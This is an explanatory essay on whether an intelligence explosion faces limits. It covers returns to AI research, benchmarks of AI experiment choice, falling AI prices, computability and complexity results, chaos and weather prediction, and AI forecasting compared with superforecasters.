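Let L be the amount of thinking and C the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. Davidson and Houlden assume that research output is

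√(L × C)

so 900 times as much thinking gives 30 times as much output. (Allowing for duplicated work reduces this to about 15.) More thinking always helps in this formula, however scarce the chips. But suppose output is instead

2/(1/L + 1/C)

Then 900 times as much thinking gives only 1.998 times as much output, and an infinite amount gives exactly 2 times as much. The two formulas differ in what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An explosion driven by software alone is possible under the first formula, but under the second it ends almost immediately.

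Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research depends too much on experiments for thinking to replace them. According to Davidson and Houlden, they doubt that a software explosion could improve algorithms more than tenfold. The same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data on four leading AI companies to try to measure the elasticity, or how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. Thinking replaced it easily in the version of their model that counted all computing power alike, but hardly at all in the version that assumed useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

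The second version has some support. Tillman and Davidson discuss algorithms that help only at large scale, such as the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a model for each input). A large group of automated researchers limited to small experiments could miss the next such algorithm.

Davidson and Houlden reply that this has always been so. Companies have bought many more chips, but their largest models have grown just as fast, so researchers can't run many more full-scale experiments than before. Software has kept improving anyway. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to work only about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That is a substantial loss, but much smaller than it would be if chips were all that mattered. The interviews are weak evidence, though, because the researchers were guessing about conditions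 they had not worked under.

Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI in 2024, thinks chips matter far more. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his November interview on the No Priors podcast, he calls a common calculation plainly wrong. In that calculation, progress doubles if AI does half of all research work, becomes ten times faster if AI does 90 percent, and becomes a hundred times faster if AI does 99 percent. McGrew objects that even in 2024, OpenAI was short of GPUs and networks, not researchers.

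He estimates that companies make about 35 percent of the discoveries their GPUs would allow. Full automation might raise this to 90 percent, a single jump about as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o3. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add little, and progress would level off until someone built more data centres.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that there is a fixed maximum researchers can get out of a given set of chips. McGrew's figures put human researchers at about a third of that maximum, so even a perfect researcher could get only 2.9 times as much out of each chip as people do now. But a better theory of how networks learn might make whole classes of experiment unnecessary, and nobody knows how much experimentation it could eliminate.

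### Testing AI's choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a recent benchmark that bears directly on McGrew's argument, measures how efficiently AI models use experiments. It has eight new research tasks, such as choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The model designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate AI writes all the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

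Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4. At 2.3 times, it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. At that rate, a model would pass McGrew's maximum of 2.9 about a month after Opus 5.5. If this also happened in full-scale research, his 35 percent would be too high.

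However, the models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be real because scores typically rise fast at the start of a project and then flatten. Once scores flatten, a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final score in half the time and still finish only a little ahead. Doubling the efficiency of experiments is therefore worth much less than doubling the quality of the results.

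The tasks are also easier than real research because they have a clear score that takes only minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, and they rarely repeated an experiment to check.

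None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a truly new component. Most of them combined known methods or tuned existing ones. The human experts invented nothing new either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. But if further progress depends on deeper ideas, the three-month trend might not last.

TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on, where models look weaker. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The Claude model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later wrote. The models often found the right general direction but fell well short in turning it into a specific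 approach. Both benchmarks reward agreement with people, so an AI would lose points for disagreeing with them even when its judgement was better.

Jaffe and Sherburn then added their trend to two existing forecasts, in what they call naive extrapolations. In the first, the AI Futures Model, better choice of experiments can be enough on its own to make research accelerate. Adding the trend raised the chance of this from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

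The second forecast comes from the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who asked in September 2026 when AI could keep algorithmic progress going by itself. They concluded that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. From the speed-ups that companies reported, they estimated that each point raises it by only about 9 percent. Adding TasteVal's trend closes the gap under most of their assumptions, but only in a fully automated company that spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 percent of spending. A few jobs that AI can't do could therefore be enough to keep progress from sustaining itself.

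### What falling prices show

Prices are a broader test of whether AI progress has begun to slow. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall.

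That example is much steeper than the average because prices fall fastest for abilities that have only just appeared. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's full report, which found that the cost of matching a record score falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. Over a year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second fivefold. The slowdown could mean that each ability has a minimum price, which developers approach more and more slowly. But companies can also charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up, so part of the early fall may come from competition instead of better software.

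*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers only five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and developers may have tuned their models to do well on them. The measurements begin in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Although existing abilities have become very cheap, advancing the frontier costs AI companies more, with spending on training the leading language models rising about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

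Prices alone are not enough to calculate r either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running AI about threefold a year, with the rest of the decline coming from hardware, competition and more efficient operation. A threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings, so r is above 1 only if total research effort, including the work done by AI, doubles fewer than 1.6 times a year. The AI companies have the records needed to work this out, and Tillman and Davidson argue for publishing them.

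## Does mathematics cap what any intelligence can do?

Mathematics limits every intelligence, but no known theorem puts a ceiling near human ability. For some kinds of question, no program can answer every case. For many others, every known method takes impossibly long on large cases, but nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Some beliefs about which problems are hard have turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, AI refuted a belief of this kind that computer scientists had relied on for about 25 years.

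### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had such a program, H. They could write another program, D, which takes a program's code and uses H to predict what that program will do when it receives its own code as input. If H predicts that it will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that it will run forever, D stops. When D receives its own code, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist. Mathematicians call the problem of determining whether any given program will stop undecidable.

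Five years earlier, the logician Kurt Gödel had proved a similar limit on mathematical proof. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a program, and is strong enough for arithmetic, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Turing's result helps explain why. If such a set proved only truths and settled every question about which programs stop, a program could answer all those questions by searching through the proofs one by one, but Turing showed that no program can answer them all.

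Programmers have built a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, that has fewer than 750 internal states and searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but this can't be proved from the axioms. It is easier to determine whether much smaller machines stop. In 2024 an online collaboration worked out which five-state machines stop when they start on a blank tape, and found that the slowest of those takes 47,176,870 steps. So people or machines can still solve many cases of an undecidable problem. Finding proofs is also undecidable in general, but AI has still proved theorems such as the Navier–Stokes result.

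Undecidability also affects self-improvement. A related theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, shows that no program can check every possible program for a given kind of behaviour. An AI therefore can't have a perfect test of whether every successor it might design will behave as intended. But it can limit itself to designs that it knows how to check.

### Can people see truths that machines can't?

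The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). For any consistent machine that proves theorems, Gödel's method produces a sentence that the machine can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, so no machine can match a human mathematician.

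The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the machine is consistent. Nobody knows how to establish that for a machine as complicated as a mathematician, and people's beliefs are often inconsistent. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that people can do one thing that machines can't, and machines could still be far better at everything else, including AI research.

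### The most intelligent agent on paper

*Universal AI* is a mathematical description of an agent that is as intelligent as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it and called the agent AIXI. Its intelligence is measured by the Legg–Hutter score, which Hutter devised with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The score averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

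score = sum over tasks of 2^(−K) × (average reward the agent earns on the task)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A 10-bit task therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

AIXI chooses its actions by a similar rule. It weights every program that could have produced its observations so far by 2^(−L), where L is the program's length, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. After seeing 0101010101, for example, it gives the short program "repeat 01" much more weight than longer programs that print the same ten digits and then do something else.

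No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require determining which of these programs ever produce an output, which is Turing's problem again. Hutter also described a version that a computer could run. It uses only programs of up to L bits, runs each for at most t steps, and takes about t × 2^L steps to make one decision. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe has performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Even if t were 1, that many operations would be enough for one decision only if the programs were limited to 398 bits, or about 50 characters of text.

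Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence on a scale somewhere between people and Universal AI (AIXI). They think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because limits from physics and complexity theory would still apply.

AIXI is less useful for showing how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised system can beat it on a narrow set of tasks, and its advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks becomes very broad. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, AIXI might never try anything new, because it would consider permanent failure the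 likely result. Universal AI does show that the general idea of intelligence doesn't stop at the human level. How close a real machine could get to AIXI depends on computing power, and so on how hard problems are to solve.

### Trying every possibility

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is 3SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to satisfy every condition. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but there are 2^n possible answers, so each extra variable doubles the number to try.

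If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer ran at the physical limit for as long as the universe has existed, it could perform about 2.3 × 10^68 operations, or 2^227. The table shows how many yes/no variables different computers could handle by trying every combination, assuming each try takes only one operation.

| Computer | Running time | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's computers | One year | 94 |
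| All the world's computers | Age of the universe | 128 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | One second | 168 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | Age of the universe | 227 |
| The whole observable universe | Since the Big Bang | 398 |

The fourth row has 40 orders of magnitude more computation than the first, but this adds only 133 variables. A school timetable can easily involve more yes/no choices than that. So blind search fails even on modest problems, and no improvement in hardware will change that.

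### Do hard problems flatten the gains from intelligence?

Some critics argue that this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because if the important problems are this hard, a much more intelligent AI will solve only slightly larger ones and gain little from doing so. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern lays out this argument as a series of premises and rejects most of them.

The technologist Ramez Naam applied the argument to self-improvement. Suppose that building a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N^2, so doubling its intelligence takes four times the effort. In his example, a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. That mind has twice the ability, so with the same time and hardware it can put in twice the effort, which is enough to build one of intelligence 2.83. The next minds reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series never passes 4.

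But the result depends on keeping the hardware fixed, as Gwern points out. If each generation in Naam's example also had twice as much computing power as the last, the series would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The N^2 doesn't come from complexity theory either, because nobody has proved how hard it is to design a better mind. Naam's assumption amounts to setting the returns to research, r, at one half, which is within the range Davidson and Houlden consider for software but well below their median of 1.2.

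Gwern's more general reply is that complexity theory mostly describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly, and real problems are usually easier. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have found the shortest trip for one set of 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. For a map of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a trip within 0.0474 percent of the shortest by 2007. Their programs exploited structure in the maps, such as the tendency of good routes to join nearby cities. Programs that solve puzzles like 3SAT also routinely handle cases with millions of variables.

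Gwern also expects better code and more hardware to help a lot. They do help a lot with problems whose difficulty grows as N^2, where a million times as much computation is enough for problems a thousand times larger. They help much less with blind search, where the same increase adds only 20 variables. A more intelligent agent therefore gains mainly by finding structure that others have missed.

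Small advantages can also matter a lot when agents compete. Someone who wins 55 percent of points wins about 84 percent of 101-point matches and about 99.9 percent of 1,001-point matches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues similarly that machines could defeat people without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours.

These replies refute the general argument, but on some tasks there is little room left to improve. If today's methods already plan routes within a fraction of a percent of the best possible, a superintelligence can't save a delivery company much fuel by planning better ones. It would have to find savings elsewhere, perhaps by changing what the company delivers or where it keeps its stock.

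### A floor under matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in today's AI models is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps. Over several decades, mathematicians found methods that lower the exponent to about 2.37 for very large matrices, and many expected it to eventually reach 2.

In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). This is a proved ceiling on an operation that AI depends on, so it is worth calculating how much room it leaves. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors:

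| Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary method) | 10^12 |
| 2.37 (best before 2026) | 3 × 10^9 |
| 2.25 (proved minimum) | 10^9 |
| 2 (what many expected) | 10^8 |

Going from 2.37 to the minimum therefore gains only about a factor of three. In theory, the ordinary method that most software uses is a thousand times above the minimum, but the most advanced methods have such large constant factors that they are slower than it on matrices of any practical size. The blogger Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

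The theorem applies to exact products of arbitrary matrices. AI models already use rounded numbers, and developers can skip parts of a calculation that hardly affect the result. A future AI might also need far fewer multiplications to learn the same thing. So a proved limit on AI's most common operation doesn't limit how much better AI software can become.

### How hard is a good approximation?

If exact answers take too long, an AI could settle for good approximations, as Gwern suggests. In October 2026, an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed that approximation has limits too. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a puzzle in which the player colours the points of a network. For each pair of connected points, a rule sets which colour the second must have, given the colour of the first. The rules may conflict, so the aim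 is to satisfy as many as possible.

If all the rules can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy, because choosing a colour for one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. It becomes hard when a few rules conflict. The theorem implies that, with enough colours, it is as hard as solving 3SAT to tell a puzzle where 99 percent of the rules can be satisfied from one where no colouring satisfies more than 1 percent. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the new proofs, describes how OpenAI's proof converts any 3SAT problem into a colouring puzzle of this kind. The computer-checked form of OpenAI's proof fills 475 files.

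Computer scientists had already worked out what would follow from the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), it identifies the best algorithm for every problem whose aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that even slightly beating the standard approximation is now known to be NP-hard for many such problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for 3SAT and every other problem whose answers are easy to check.

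Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. An algorithm from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent of the maximum possible number, and the new theorem shows that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. Even a perfect solver could separate at most 14 percent more pairs than this algorithm, so the gains from intelligence flatten on this task.

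The theorem limits only what an algorithm can guarantee for every guest list, including the hardest ones. On ordinary lists, both the standard algorithm and cleverer ones can do better than 87.8 percent. So the theorem doesn't show that approximations will be poor on the problems AI meets in practice.

### P versus NP, and an assumption that failed

These hardness results still depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP are different. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose answers a computer can check that quickly. Most researchers believe the assumption, which implies that no polynomial-time method exists for 3SAT. If P and NP were the same, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time method, and hardness results like the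 one for Unique Games would no longer rule out fast methods.

Nobody has settled the question. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how hard it is to prove that problems are hard, and quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser comparing the search for a proof to going into the wilderness. The Romanian news article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that in late November 2026, after Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson said he thought for the first time that a solution to P versus NP might be near.

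One stronger assumption has already failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The best methods already took only about 1.31^n steps instead of 2^n. ETH allowed further improvement, but said that the base could not get arbitrarily close to 1. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

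2^(O(n log log n/√(log n)))

where O hides a constant factor. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n/√(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any base above 1, however close, the new algorithms therefore win eventually.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates how large a 3SAT problem must be for Anthropic's algorithm to beat the best existing methods at counting its solutions. A problem with as many conditions as variables would need about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin used Claude to improve the analysis and the algorithm, which reduced this to about 2^420, or 10^126. That is still more conditions than the observable universe could store, even at Davies's limit of 10^122 bits. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could help with general 3SAT problems below about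 2^6,000 variables, so a practical algorithm would need a different approach.

Most of the research built on ETH can also be kept in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(L^0.99) for satisfiability problems of length L. When L is 1,000, that is about 2^933, so the limit is almost as strict as under ETH. They show that the usual method of deriving hardness results from ETH also works with this hypothesis, with a very small loss in the exponent. They also list even weaker hypotheses to use if this one is false.

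Experts had both overestimated and underestimated how hard some problems are. Many researchers trusted ETH, which was false, while others doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which was true. The computer scientist Boaz Barak vocally doubted the conjecture until a partial proof in 2018 changed his mind. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH, said he felt vindicated by its refutation, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. It would therefore be unwise to treat experts' beliefs about which problems are hard as firm limits on a superintelligence.

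### Codes that nobody has proved secure

The difference between proved and assumed hardness matters most in practice in cryptography. A 256-bit encryption key has 2^256 possible values. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running for the age of the universe, could try only about one in 500 million of them. But an attacker who finds a mathematical shortcut doesn't have to try them all, and nobody has proved that the codes in common use have no shortcut. A general proof that codes with short, reusable keys are secure would also prove that P and NP are different.

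*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

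This finding is separate from the refutation of ETH. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi, said its refutation doesn't threaten computer security, though follow-up work might force people to strengthen encryption and could expose data encrypted years ago, according to Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA*.

Some secrets are provably safe from any intelligence. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted text learns nothing about the message except its length. Every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so more thinking can't help. This limit comes from missing information, so it would hold even if P equaled NP.

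### Is it intractable to learn human-level AI?

A more direct argument is that machine learning can't produce human-level AI. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer who can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with the ways a person might respond. She may use any learning method, but it must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person. To meet that standard, the program only has to give acceptable responses slightly more often than random guessing would.

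Van Rooij and colleagues show that even this is intractable in general. Their proof uses a problem that earlier work had shown to be NP-hard, in which a computer must decide from examples whether some small program fits them perfectly or no small program does better than chance. A fast method for the engineer's task would solve this problem too, since she could run the method on the examples and test whether the resulting program beats chance. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised method, which most researchers consider very unlikely. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI will not arrive this way in the foreseeable future.

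The proof is weakest where it moves from examples in general to examples of human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The hard cases are artificial sets of examples that encode difficult puzzles. To apply the theorem to people, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that learning it is equally hard. They would also have to account for each learning method finding some patterns much more easily than others.

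The theorem's low standard strengthens this objection. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, so at least some rich human behaviour is learnable. A defender could reply that the theorem describes what happens as situations become ever larger and more complex, and that today's models have learned only the easier cases. That may be true, but then the theorem doesn't establish at what size learning becomes too hard, or whether that size is above or below what human-level AI requires.

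AI can also learn in ways other than imitating people. A program that searches for proofs can learn from a proof checker, which checks whether each attempt is correct even when no person has found a proof. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't cover that kind of learning.

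## Are there things that no intelligence can predict or learn quickly?

No intelligence can predict everything or learn everything quickly. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow so fast that even vastly better measurements extend a forecast by only days or weeks. Some facts take years to discover because the experiments take years. But human performance is rarely at these limits. AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, and it outperforms expert persuaders in text conversations and generalist doctors on difficult diagnoses.

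### What better measurements buy

Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error passes about 6 degrees. That takes six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Instruments a thousand times better would start with an error of 0.0001 degrees. A thousand is about 2^10, so the error needs ten more doublings to reach 6 degrees, and the forecast lasts 32 days. The next thousandfold improvement would again add only 20 days. In general,

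horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses a simple chaotic equation to apply this to superintelligence. In the equation, an object's position each second is the square of its position one second earlier, minus 1.9. If an observer measures the starting position to within one angstrom, about the width of an atom, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it to 74 seconds. Even measuring to the Planck length, which is 25 orders of magnitude smaller than an angstrom, extends it only to about two and a half minutes. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, and therefore only slightly more intelligent.

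The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that success depends on long forecasts of chaotic systems, when it often depends on repeated short ones. A bicycle is unstable, and nobody could predict its path a minute ahead from one push, but a rider stays upright by correcting it constantly. Statistical predictions can still be accurate in chaotic systems. The object in the example always stays between −2 and 2, and a rough measurement is enough to know that. A small lead can also be valuable, as in the paper's own example of a machine that predicts share prices five seconds before its rivals.

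### Lorenz's finite horizon

In the temperature example, a good enough instrument could extend the forecast to any date. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may be impossible for the atmosphere, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a large storm may take days to double, while an error inside a single thundercloud may take only about an hour. Errors in the clouds then spread to the storms.

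Suppose that measuring all the large weather systems perfectly gives an eight-day forecast. Measuring features half that size adds four days, halving the size again adds two, and halving it once more adds one. The total approaches 16 days but never exceeds it, however fine the measurements. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, where each doubling of precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast.

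The limit on weather prediction is usually put at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues rather than to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in real weather. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

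### What AI weather models have changed

AI models trained on about 40 years of records now forecast the weather better than the best physics-based models on many common measures, and they need far less computation. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from data alone would have required 10^30 years of records. That estimate was for a method that searches the past for a day very like today and looks at what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

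But AI models have not removed the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models are accurate partly because their training data leaves out small, fast processes. The models learn how such processes affect large weather systems on average, without picking up the errors that grow so quickly at small scales. The researchers tested four versions of Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. The version that uses one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing fast, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

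Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting weather conditions given to GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had actually happened. With the best starting conditions, forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, about twice the traditional limit. But finding those conditions required knowing the outcome. When they gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21 percent, compared with 86 percent at ten days in GraphCast, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. If small errors also grow too slowly in GraphCast, as they do in the AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested, the 33-day result may overstate how predictable the real atmosphere is. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but no one has yet beaten it by a wide margin in a real forecast of day-to-day weather.

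### Chaos, chance and irreducibility

The future of a chaotic system can be completely fixed and still be unpredictable, because the forecaster doesn't know the present precisely enough. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, by contrast, nothing about a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, so even perfect knowledge of the atom would not help. Physicists can still predict very accurately what fraction of a trillion such atoms will decay in an hour. A chaotic system can also magnify a random quantum event until it changes the weather.

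A third obstacle, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, remains even when someone knows the present exactly and nothing is random. One example is a row of black and white cells that produces a new row at each step, using a simple rule about neighbouring cells. Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that, for some rules, the only way to find the millionth row is to work through all the rows before it. By contrast, astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse without simulating every day until then.

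Better instruments help a little against chaos and not at all against quantum randomness. A faster computer helps against the irreducibility Wolfram describes. If a system takes one step a day and a computer can simulate a billion steps a second, the computer can predict the system very far ahead without any shortcut. Irreducibility is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the system is as fast and complicated as the computer predicting it, such as when an AI tries to forecast the decisions of an equally capable AI.

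### Are people already near the ceiling?

None of this shows how close people are to the limits on any particular task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people are already very close on many tasks. They think AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess, where human slowness is a severe handicap. On other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster or planner could remove because events are partly random.

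They made two testable predictions. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. The second was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to think this limit lies at the human level. The best forecasters in 1980 were professional pundits. By 2010 they were "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and later they were teams of superforecasters with software. Anyone who had assumed that the best performance so far was the limit would have been wrong each time.

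In a second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens gives the example of predicting protein shapes. Accuracy had levelled off at about 40 percent before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The plateau came from the methods people were using, although it had looked like a limit. These replies show that a plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling, but they can't establish that forecasting resembles protein folding, which has a stable answer that a laboratory can check.

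### Forecasting

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is a test that is continuously updated with new questions about economic data, conflicts and other events. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* to comparing the AI systems with people who had not taken part for two years.

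Many of the questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the market's price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 entrants tested by August, human or AI, had clearly beaten the price they were given. A system could do well on those questions largely by copying the market.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, compares people and AI systems more directly, because they predict the same events at the same time. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave AI only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system won on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent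 less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over years.

A later post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, said AI matched or beat the top human forecasters on standard questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, shortly before AI solved one of mathematics' Millennium Problems, they put the chance of that happening that year at 5 percent.

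If AI matches people, that doesn't tell us whether it has reached a ceiling, because a system that will go far beyond the human level also has to reach that level first. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, thinks there is little room left above it. He and his colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only a few percent at predicting sports results and box-office takings. He compares most such questions to predicting next month's weather.

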